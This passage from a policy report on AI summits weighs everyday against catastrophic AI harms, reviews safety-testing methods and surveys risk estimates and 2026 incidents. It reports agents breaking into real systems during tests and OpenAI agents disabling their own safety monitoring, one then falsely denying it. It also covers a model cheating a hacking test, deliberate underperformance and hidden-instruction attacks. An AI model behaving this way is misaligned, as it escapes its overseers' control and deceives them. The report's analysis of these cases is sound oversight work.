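People who accept that the problems are connected may still want separate meetings. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Stephen Cave in 2019, calls it a mistake to see the two sets of concerns as disconnected. After the Paris summit, he still argued against combining them in India. These positions are consistent because related problems can need different experts and different negotiations.

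### Concern can grow faster than a summit's time

The evidence on public opinion gives little reason to fear that concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about the other. But ministers have limited time to meet, and adding members uses up the same hours as adding subjects. In a hypothetical six-hour meeting where each delegation speaks for three minutes on every subject, 28 delegations would need 84 minutes per subject and could cover four. With 90 delegations, one subject would take four and a half hours, leaving too little time for a second.

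Side events are less limited, so a session on deepfakes in New Delhi did not prevent anyone from holding another on biological weapons at the same time. The scarce resource was time with the people who could commit a government or a company to something.

Negotiators can also make only so many demands before companies refuse to sign. Two companies refused even the light New Delhi commitments. If the hosts had asked for reports on risk thresholds as well as usage data and multilingual tests, more companies might have refused. Asking for thresholds instead might have meant dropping the multilingual tests. The two aims can compete here, although nobody outside the talks knows how close the other companies were to refusing.

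The two kinds of work draw on partly separate staff and money. A biologist who tests models for help with pathogens could not easily take over the rating of health advice in Hindi, which supports Ravindran's view that there are enough researchers for both. But salaries come out of shared budgets, and his own Trusted AI Commons did not get the money it needed to develop tests. An organisation can also drop one subject as it specialises in another, as Britain's institute did when it became the AI Security Institute and gave up its work on bias. Politics may have influenced that decision as much as a shortage of staff did.

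Budgets can also grow when concern grows. Fear of catastrophe helped persuade Sunak to set up that institute, and without that fear the money would probably not have gone to fighting discrimination. Britain's spending on extreme risks therefore did not necessarily take money from work on everyday harms.

The summit texts do not fit very well with the idea that attention to everyday harms, such as biased software, comes at the expense of attention to catastrophic ones, such as engineered pandemics. Paris fits to some extent, since its statement mentioned AI safety less often than Seoul's and dealt with human rights and inclusivity. But the Bletchley governments wrote about both kinds of harm, and the New Delhi governments wrote about neither, giving the space to access and growth instead.

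## Whether the same tests and safeguards serve both aims

Some tools serve both aims, mainly those that protect a model from misuse or reveal its failures. Tests for the two aims overlap much less, because everyday harm depends on how a model usually behaves, while extreme risk depends on the most that someone could get it to do. If one set of tests could find both kinds of harm, governments could fund a single laboratory, and companies would not need to make different testing promises from one summit to the next.

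### An average and a maximum

Testers check whether a model is trustworthy by imitating its ordinary users and reporting how often it gets typical requests wrong. A health service can use a result of 4 percent to estimate how often patients will get bad advice.

A tester looking for dangerous capabilities imitates a determined person with skill and time. The tester picks a few difficult tasks that stand in for harmful ones, such as breaking into a practice computer, and gives the model software tools, careful instructions and many attempts. Some testers also switch off the model's refusals, since someone who stole the model or a clever user might get past them. The tester then reports the best result and how close it is to a threshold. The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their capabilities in hacking, chemistry and biology.

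If a model solves a dangerous task in 5 percent of its attempts, someone who can try 20 times and can tell when an answer works has about a 64 percent chance of success, assuming the attempts are independent. The average success rate understates that risk. It is a better measure for a patient with a medical question, who usually asks once and may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

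A sample of ordinary requests would also miss the people who matter most for extreme risk. If one request in a million came from someone planning an attack, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 percent chance of including one.

Safeguards need another kind of test, one that measures how much work it takes to defeat them. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's specialists needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, although every system still had some weakness. A survey of typical users would have revealed neither fact, because they don't attack the system.

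### One upgrade, two results

Suppose the health service that runs the invented assistant Nila replaces its old model with Heron. Heron is also invented, and its developer tested it with volunteers planning a laboratory procedure.

| Test | Old model | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in English | 4% | 2% |
| Wrong answers in Hindi | 10% | 4% |
| Volunteers who produce a workable laboratory plan | 15% | 40% |
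| Developer's threshold for the laboratory test | 25% | 25% |

Nila receives 400,000 questions a day in Hindi, so the upgrade cuts wrong answers from 40,000 to 16,000 a day. The upgrade also takes the model past the threshold. Both changes may have the same cause. If Heron knows more biology and explains procedures more clearly, it will be more useful to patients and to a would-be attacker. An official who saw only the error rates would call the new model safer and see no reason to run the laboratory test.

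The developer can add filters against dangerous requests, so patients need not give up the better answers. But a filter that blocks questions about pathogens might also block a nurse's question about how an infection spreads through a ward. The developer would have to run the everyday test again after adding the filter, to see how many useful answers it had blocked.

### What the safety institutes tested together

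The international network of safety institutes has tried both kinds of test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three published joint exercises: a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, a larger exercise in February 2025 and another in July 2025, which the United States did not join. It found no later ones. The February exercise included tests in ten languages. In July the institutes tested agents, with one team studying fraud and leaks of private information and another studying hacking.

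| | Languages, February 2025 | Fraud and leaks by agents, July 2025 | Hacking by agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Singapore | Singapore | Britain |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One larger closed model and one smaller open model, both unnamed | Two open models, both unnamed |
| Languages | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili, Telugu | Not compared |
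| Material | Up to 699 requests per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each |
| Main measure | Acceptable answers: 85.1% for one model, 73.7% for the other | Safe conduct: about 46% for the closed model, 23% for the open one | Share of tasks solved under different conditions |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the February language tests. The requests covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk a model out of its rules. People fluent in each language judged the answers. Both models were usually a little safer in English, with the other languages within about 10 to 15 percentage points. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

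These were small tests of models that are now old, and most results came from a single run, but the lessons about method have lasted better. An AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones, often because it had approved an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice. It can also be hard to say whether a confused answer is safe. One model, asked in Telugu about a Japanese man's family, produced garbled Telugu and then switched to English to describe the actress Reese Witherspoon.

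The July exercise gave agents simulated tools for jobs such as sending messages and moving money. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a harmful instruction hidden in a file, or asked for clarification before doing something risky. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower pass rates than in the February tests, though the models and tasks were different. The rates were low partly because a technical failure could count against an agent just as an unsafe act did. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the harmless tasks.

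The hacking team wanted to know what the agents could achieve. One model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in the easier set on some attempts but failed them on others, so a tester who allowed only one attempt at each task could easily have misjudged it. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process brought almost no extra successes. Faults in the practice computers, such as missing files, turned up in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts and 40 percent of the other's, so either model may have been more capable than its score suggested.

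Even within one exercise, the two teams needed different tasks, models and measures. They could share people, and institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse both sets of results. Both teams also learned to read the full record of an agent's actions, which can reveal a dangerous plan that did not succeed as well as a tool that broke.

### Weak safeguards or weak skills

Testing safeguards in different languages offers the best chance of serving both aims. If a model's safeguards work properly only in English, a Telugu speaker gets less protection from bad advice, and someone seeking help with a weapon can get around the safeguards by using another language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a research review, describes consistent evidence that safeguards have been weaker in languages with little training data. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2024 study in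 which models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in such languages.

Newer models do better. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the older test on 13 models, most of them released in 2025. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5 percent of the time in the less-resourced languages and 22.2 percent in the best-resourced ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The leading American companies' models all had gaps of less than three percentage points, but some open models had much larger gaps, up to 17 points. Stronger models have appeared since, so these results are only a rough guide to today's models. Even in the best-resourced languages, more than a fifth of the answers were unsafe, so similar results across languages do not mean the models are safe.

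A model can also look safe in a language because it isn't good enough at that language to do harm. In the July exercise, both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team that studied the Farsi results found that the agents were worse at following the instructions and operating the tools in Farsi, not more careful. The team expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

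That improvement is under way across the less-resourced languages. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that average translation scores in these languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases, while the best-resourced languages were already above 0.8. The best recent models reach about 0.74. Large gaps remain. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that the top model scored 93.0 in a group of well-resourced languages and 79.4 in a less-resourced group. Each gain helps ordinary speakers but also removes some of the protection that came from the models' incompetence, so a safeguard test that a model passed last year may be weak evidence about its successor.

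Many tests cannot distinguish safe behavior from a lack of ability. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) objects that existing multilingual tests reduce safety to whether a model refuses, and often fail to separate safety from grammatical errors. The same problem arises with agents that operate phones. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates agents that choose safely from those that merely fail, and finds a weak correlation of 0.239 between general ability and its measure of safe choices.

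Lee and colleagues' main experiment shows how one test can help with both aims. They compared how 14 models responded in English and Korean to 1,235 harmful requests on subjects including weapons, terrorism and fraud, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. The team wrote 496 of these pairs and took the other 739 from an earlier test, FORTRESS. Most of the models gave less harmful answers in Korean, and their average risk score was about 10 points lower out of 100. But some models also refused up to twice as many of the harmless requests in Korean. A Korean factory manager asking how to store chemicals safely might be refused an answer that an American manager would get.

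Without the harmless requests, the researchers would have counted all of this caution as a success. The wording of the requests also affected the result. When the team reduced the harmful requests to a plain sentence or two, the general-purpose open models complied more often in Korean than in English. A national institute would therefore be unwise to rely on tests that use only one style of request.

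### The "Safetywashing" study

Some tests described as safety tests mostly measure general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, a paper named after the practice of presenting a more capable model as a safer one. They calculated one capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 general tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score used the combination of results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in their results.

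They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that the two rankings were identical, and minus 100 percent that they were exactly reversed. In every safety test a higher score meant a safer model:

| What the test measured | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising ethical considerations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
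| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% and 79% |
| Avoiding social bias (three tests) | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safeguards (three tests) | −43% to −28% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −88% to −81% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on about half of the safety tests largely tracked models' general ability. They recommended that designers of safety tests publish how closely scores correlate with general ability, and that companies claim progress on safety only when they have improved it by more than the model's general progress would explain.

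Their numbers do not divide neatly into everyday harms and extreme risks, because the everyday measures did not all improve as models became more capable. Factual accuracy, which is central to everyday trustworthiness, did improve, and companies have commercial reasons to keep improving it even without pressure from a summit. But more capable models were not reliably less biased, and they flattered users more, which supports Ravindran's fear of chatbots that take their users' side in a quarrel. Governments that want to reduce everyday harm therefore have more reason to press for work on fairness and flattery than on general accuracy, although accuracy in neglected languages may still need government pressure.

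A test can still be useful when the correlation is high. A patient who gets the right dose benefits whether safety research or a bigger model produced the improvement. The objection is to a company taking credit for safety when the same upgrade may have made its model more useful to an attacker, as Heron's did. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy and dangerous knowledge rose together in the models they studied.

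Later work supports the warning more clearly than it supports the numbers, which came from models that are now old. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated honesty from accuracy by testing whether models would lie under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *Frontier Lag* (2026) used the 2024 study as a template for checking academic claims about what AI can do.

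The closest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more academic knowledge were better at ordinary tasks, with a correlation of 0.60. They were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, although the correlation between knowledge and avoiding this behavior weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the researchers included more models. In the original group, knowledge had almost no correlation with resisting attempts to bypass safeguards. The researchers treat these results as exploratory, and with so few models the true correlations could be quite different.

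They also found that three of the tests ranked the same 18 models in different orders. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first for not completing harmful tasks and last for recognising harmless behaviour as harmless. The first of these tests counts a failed attempt as safe. On another measure, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of 21 models. A buyer who asks for a single safety score could end up with a model that is merely incompetent or one that labels everything unsafe.

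### What the multilingual pledge would detect

The stronger multilingual tests that the companies pledged in New Delhi could reveal many everyday faults. Good tests would catch Hindi answers that give the wrong dose, or Bengali answers that cite another country's laws. They could also catch excessive refusals, like those in Korean, if companies included harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

Much depends on what companies choose to test. Bhatia and colleagues cite Microsoft research that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one existing test. Few tests cover a specific use, so a model might do well on general Tagalog tests and still give poor advice on reproductive health in the Philippines. They want companies to publish detailed results and let independent researchers run their own tests, because a company that chooses its evaluators has some control over what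 they look for.

Such tests would not reveal dangerous capabilities. A model that gives excellent help in every language would score well, but the results would not show whether it could break into a computer network when used as an agent.

Companies could get more from the work by adding harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in every language. Finding skilled translators is a large part of the effort, and a company keeping the pledge already needs them. Lee and colleagues' translators took 10 to 25 minutes for each general task and 30 to 60 minutes for each one that needed local detail. At that rate, adapting the whole collection for another language would take roughly 430 to 900 hours, or three to six months for one person, which is a small expense for a frontier developer. The added requests would check whether the safeguards hold in that language, but biologists and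 security specialists would still have to find out what the model could do without those safeguards.

### Models that recognise a test

Tests for everyday trustworthiness and tests for catastrophic risk both become less informative if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The model may behave better than usual during the test, which would make the results a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

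An agent that recognises a test can also behave worse than it would in real use. In the July 2025 exercise, an agent created a false identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while remarking that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if the setting had seemed real. Seah and colleagues noticed at least seven cases of such awareness in English and recommended more realistic tools.

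Models that recognise when they are being tested are a smaller problem for tests of accuracy, because an ordinary question about diabetes looks much the same in a test as it does at home and gives a model no obvious reason to answer differently. They are a bigger problem for everyday tests that use contrived stories, such as a pair of loan applications that differ only in the surname. A model might treat the two applicants equally because the comparison is obvious, and still be unfair to real applicants who apply weeks apart.

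Tests for loss of control are affected most, because they are meant to show what a system would do when nobody is watching. Tests of dangerous knowledge have a related weakness, since a model could deliberately withhold correct answers. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises earlier British research in which models sometimes underperformed when told to, but showed no sign of doing so on their own.

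Cheating can raise a model's scores. The UK AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve. The model being tested tried to reach the institute's own testing systems by running code on an outside service, and set off a security alert. A tester who looked only at final scores might mistake successful cheating for skill at the intended task.

More realistic tests would help with both aims. The usage data that companies promised in New Delhi could show testers what real requests look like. Published totals would be too general for this, so companies would have to build the tests themselves without exposing private conversations. Nobody can make a realistic test of a pathogen attack from usage data, so testers of extreme risks will still need to examine how a model reached its answer and monitor it after release.

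### Reports, audits, security and honesty

Some of the work around testing serves both aims with little change. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) draw on interviews with 25 experts and divide oversight into auditing a system before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute introduces their work in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* and warns that trust in AI will depend on the quality of this oversight as systems take on longer tasks with less supervision.

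Incident reporting is the easiest safeguard to share. A clinic might report that Nila recommended the wrong dose, and a developer might report that an agent had left its test environment. In both cases investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what it did and who can stop it. They also need the company to have kept records. One office could receive both reports but would have to handle them differently. It could collect hundreds of dosing errors to find a pattern, whereas an escaped agent might need a response within the hour, before there was a second case for comparison.

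Independent auditors also need similar rights whatever they are looking for. Bhatia and colleagues want companies to stop threatening good-faith researchers with legal action, which would help both a doctor checking medical advice in Hindi and an engineer looking for ways around a safeguard. It is harder to apply the same rule to publishing what they find. The doctor should publish the errors so that patients and hospitals can see them, but full details of a dangerous capability could help an attacker. An audit law could give both researchers access and restrict only the publication of details about dangerous capabilities.

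Training agents to ignore malicious instructions hidden in web pages serves both aims. An agent that follows such an instruction might send a patient's bank details to a thief or, if it has access to a power company's controls, cause a blackout. The July exercise tested whether agents resist these instructions. Protecting a model's weights from theft helps more with extreme risks than with everyday ones, because theft doesn't change the answers a chatbot gives a farmer.

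Honesty also matters to both groups, since a model that lies under pressure could mislead a patient about a treatment or an auditor about its own actions. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute released RealityTest, which checks whether an AI system admits to being one when asked, in text and speech and in five languages. Although the institute now concentrates on security, a consumer regulator worried about telephone fraud could use the test unchanged.

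## How pressing extreme risks looked by the end of 2026

Governments should decide how much effort to put into looking for dangerous capabilities partly by how likely a catastrophe is. The New Delhi organisers thought the danger less pressing than the Bletchley hosts had. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh told Transformer that over two years "the worst has not come true", but he accepted that risks remained and gave the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A week earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

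Singh was right that no catastrophe had happened, and that was still true in December. But a short period without a catastrophe is weak evidence about a rare event. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, the world would get through two years without one 98 percent of the time. At 10 percent a year, it would do so 81 percent of the time. The two years without a catastrophe are evidence against claims made in 2023 that disaster was imminent, but they barely count against fears of a small yearly risk or one that grows as models improve.

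### Ravindran's one in a million

In June, Ravindran spoke of an existential risk of 0.0001 percent but gave no time period. He seems to have picked the number to show how remote the danger would sound to people who lack a clinic, so it is better read as rhetoric than as an estimate.

The table below compares the figure, taken literally, with a risk of 1 percent. The last column uses the purely illustrative assumption that a summit agreement removes one-thousandth of the risk.

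| Chance that AI kills all eight billion people | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 8 |
| 1% | 80 million | 80,000 |

The last column is the relevant one for deciding what a summit should work on. However large a risk is, an agreement saves lives only if it reduces that risk, and no one knows what fraction of the danger a summit could remove. An agreement that delayed a useful medical service would also lead to deaths, which is the harm Ravindran cares about most. But the calculations understate the extreme risks, because they leave out everyone who would have been born later and count no loss if people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

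The sums also use the probability as if it were known, which makes very low figures look safer than they are. Suppose an official is 99 percent sure that the chance is one in a million but thinks there is a 1 percent possibility that it is 1 percent. The official's overall estimate should then be about 0.01 percent, a hundred times Ravindran's figure, which implies roughly 800,000 expected deaths. To rely on one in a million, a government would need to be almost certain that people with higher estimates are wrong.

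### What experts estimate

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. In 2023, one of the largest surveys of these researchers put that question to them, and the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from zero to 70 percent.

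In November 2026 Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models. The median answer was 10 percent, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This agreement adds little evidence, because the models probably repeat what people have written. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of their explanations. Someone who put the question to several chatbots could easily mistake their agreement for agreement among experts.

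The most useful recent estimates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. Experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

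| Who answered | When | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power through AI, at any time | 5% |
| Experts on various global risks | 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% |
| AI experts, slow progress | 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, rapid progress | 2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

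*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the forecasting tournament that produced the 2022 figures. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. That record may not help much with events decades away, but their lower figure is a reason not to treat the specialists' numbers as settled.

The experts in the 2026 survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08 percent in the slow world and 1 percent in the rapid one. The institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher in the rapid world, which fits its figures for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve times higher. Even the slow figure implies at least 640,000 expected deaths, 80 times the number implied by Ravindran's remark.

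Some prominent people give much higher figures. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists estimates ranging from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome to safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent for doom. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks such an outcome is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, also an AI pioneer, put the figure at 10 to 20 percent, then said that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess".

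Warnings grew stronger in September. A researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The safety researcher Paul Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. People inside AI companies may have seen models that outsiders have not, but they have no tested method for using what they have seen to estimate the probability of such outcomes.

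The word "catastrophe" causes some of the confusion. Scribner reproduces results from a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities, 21 percent for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8 percent for false information. Those figures are far above the 1 percent in the rapid world, probably because most of the harms the experts had in mind would kill far fewer than 800 million people.

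An estimate of one in a million is hard to defend, since every median in the table is at least ten thousand times higher. But the estimates do not provide a number that a finance ministry could put in a budget.

### Software flaws and runaway agents

Much of what changed in 2026 concerned computer security. On 7 April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) explains why the model worried governments without access to it. Hospitals, banks and ministries run on connected software full of such flaws. In 2017 malware that used no AI disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems before a young researcher found a way to stop it.

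By June, the organisations that Anthropic had allowed to use its Mythos model had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. This is strong evidence of what the model can do, but finding a flaw does not hurt anyone, and the software's owner can use the discovery to repair it. How much harm follows depends on whether attackers or defenders reach the flaws first.

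*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

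Other companies had similar trouble. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian portal for Medicare data, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

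In October OpenAI described two cases closer to the feared loss of control. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but had no satisfying explanation.

None of these agents is known to have escaped for good, and none caused a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published before these incidents, judged that current systems could not cause a loss of human control. Scribner notes that to cause one, an AI would need to be much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. The incidents do not overturn the report's judgement, but they show several companies' agents exceeding the limits of a task without being asked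 to, and the Medicare case shows that a government can remain unaware for months.

### The rise in attacks

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) says that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

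Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but we can't tell how many from a count of reports. One attack on a shared supplier can also produce many reports. In early December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

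These attacks could cause both kinds of harm that the summits dealt with, from everyday harm such as the theft of a customer list to extreme harm such as large-scale disruption of power or water supplies. So far, most of the confirmed damage has been the everyday kind.

### Everyday harm by the same standard

Everyday harm from AI has occurred, but its scale is uncertain. In 2024, for example, the engineering firm Arup confirmed that fraudsters had used deepfakes of its staff on a video call to trick an employee in Hong Kong into transferring about $25 million. Reliable totals for deepfake fraud are much harder to find, because victims may not know that a voice was synthetic and many never report the crime.

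The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This total includes crimes that involved no AI and omits unreported losses, so it is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem. The institute's experts expect reported losses to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many of them expect deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase. If they are right, rapid progress in frontier AI will add to everyday harm as well as extreme risk.

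There is clearer evidence of how widely people use companion chatbots than of how much harm the chatbots do. A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that those who used AI as a friend felt lonelier. Lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot, so this does not show that the chatbots made them lonely. About 93 percent of the young people had at least one strong in-person friendship.

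The worst reported cases are much more serious. Character.AI, a companion service that declared bankruptcy in October, had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. Lawsuits can establish what happened to particular children, but not how often such harm occurs. Ravindran told his interviewer, reasonably given the evidence, that he did not know the wider effects of emotional dependence and wanted researchers to study them.

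Governments rarely publish error rates for their automated decisions, so the clearest figures tend to come from scandals. In 2021 an Australian federal judge found that the government's Robodebt scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion in welfare debts from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million of it. The scheme used a crude formula that averaged people's yearly income, so it is not evidence about modern AI, but it shows how many people one faulty system can hurt before a court stops it.

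The people who put everyday harms first therefore have the stronger evidence that harm is occurring, but they have less of an advantage in measuring it. These figures don't show whether AI's everyday harms doubled in 2026 or barely grew.

### When the strongest models became unavailable

The governments at the New Delhi summit made access to AI their main subject. Within four months, the United States cut off foreign access to two of the most capable models because of what they could do.

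Even before that, Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. It let 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 other organisations use the model to repair critical systems. Britain's AI Security Institute could test it and the EU was offered access, but Chatham House warned in early June that most governments and central banks still lacked access. Anthropic then extended access to institutions in 15 partner countries, and a few undisclosed Indian organisations gained it too.

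The wider access lasted less than two weeks. The American export-control order of 12 June barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* explains.

The order surprised forecasters as well as foreign governments. In a survey that closed on 10 June, two days before the order, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028. The order did not meet the survey's criteria, because the models were already on sale, but governments were moving faster than most of the experts had expected.

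India felt the effects for months. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Trilegal's *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to the original participants in Anthropic's programme. The Indian government responded in three ways:

- **Negotiation.** S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said in July that his government was discussing access with American authorities and with Anthropic.
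- **Substitutes.** CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, set up a "war room" where staff used other models to find and repair flaws. Officials estimated that these had 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capabilities, as IANS reports in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026).
- **Independence.** The government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control, according to Kumar, in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*.

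Negotiation eventually got CERT-In access to Mythos by early November, nearly seven months after Anthropic introduced it. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quotes ministry sources who planned to use the model slowly, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The ministry was also preparing a consultation on AI rules that would cover both safety and deepfakes.

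Other countries had fewer options. Australia waited two months for Mythos Preview, yet the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* argues that training a rival model would cost too much and probably fail. Zenobia Chan (2026) writes in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, an article for The Straits Times, that her region needs AI that is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible. A summit declaration can do little to keep AI available or politically accessible, since the United States endorsed New Delhi's text on access in February, then withdrew access in June.

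Chatham House sees two paths for such countries. They can align with the United States or China in return for access, which leaves them exposed if the larger power changes its mind. Or they can coordinate, using the safety institutes' network to share warnings and help one another in a crisis. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, put more weight on leverage, advising countries to find a part of the AI supply chain that American companies cannot easily replace, as Taiwan did with computer chips. They think this matters most if progress is fast and cheaper models fall far behind the best ones.

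Both proposals differ from what speakers hoped for in New Delhi. At a session there, covered in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), Sangbu Kim of the World Bank recommended that developing countries learn to defend themselves through joint exercises with large technology companies. The advice is sensible, but after June such a country also had to consider whether the US government would let the company take part.

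### Ravindran's view in June

When Ravindran gave his interview, most people still had no access to the strongest models, and he had become less relaxed about frontier risk than his one-in-a-million remark suggests. When Nidhi Singh said the risks had changed within months of the summit, he corrected her to "weeks". He compared such developments to black swans, events people fail to anticipate, and said hardly anyone had expected models to hack so well.

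He expected the new models to disrupt software security in the short term, but not to end it. A "new equilibrium" would follow, he thought, in which programmers routinely use AI to check every piece of code for flaws. He was more worried that freely available models seemed to be gaining similar abilities, because no government can easily control their spread. Even so, he called open models a net benefit for safety.

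On access, he said that "two countries" controlled the strongest models. He wanted India to try to join them and to use its large market as leverage, and he thought India would have to deal with governments as well as companies. He admitted that he had no good answer and was "a little lost" in international politics.

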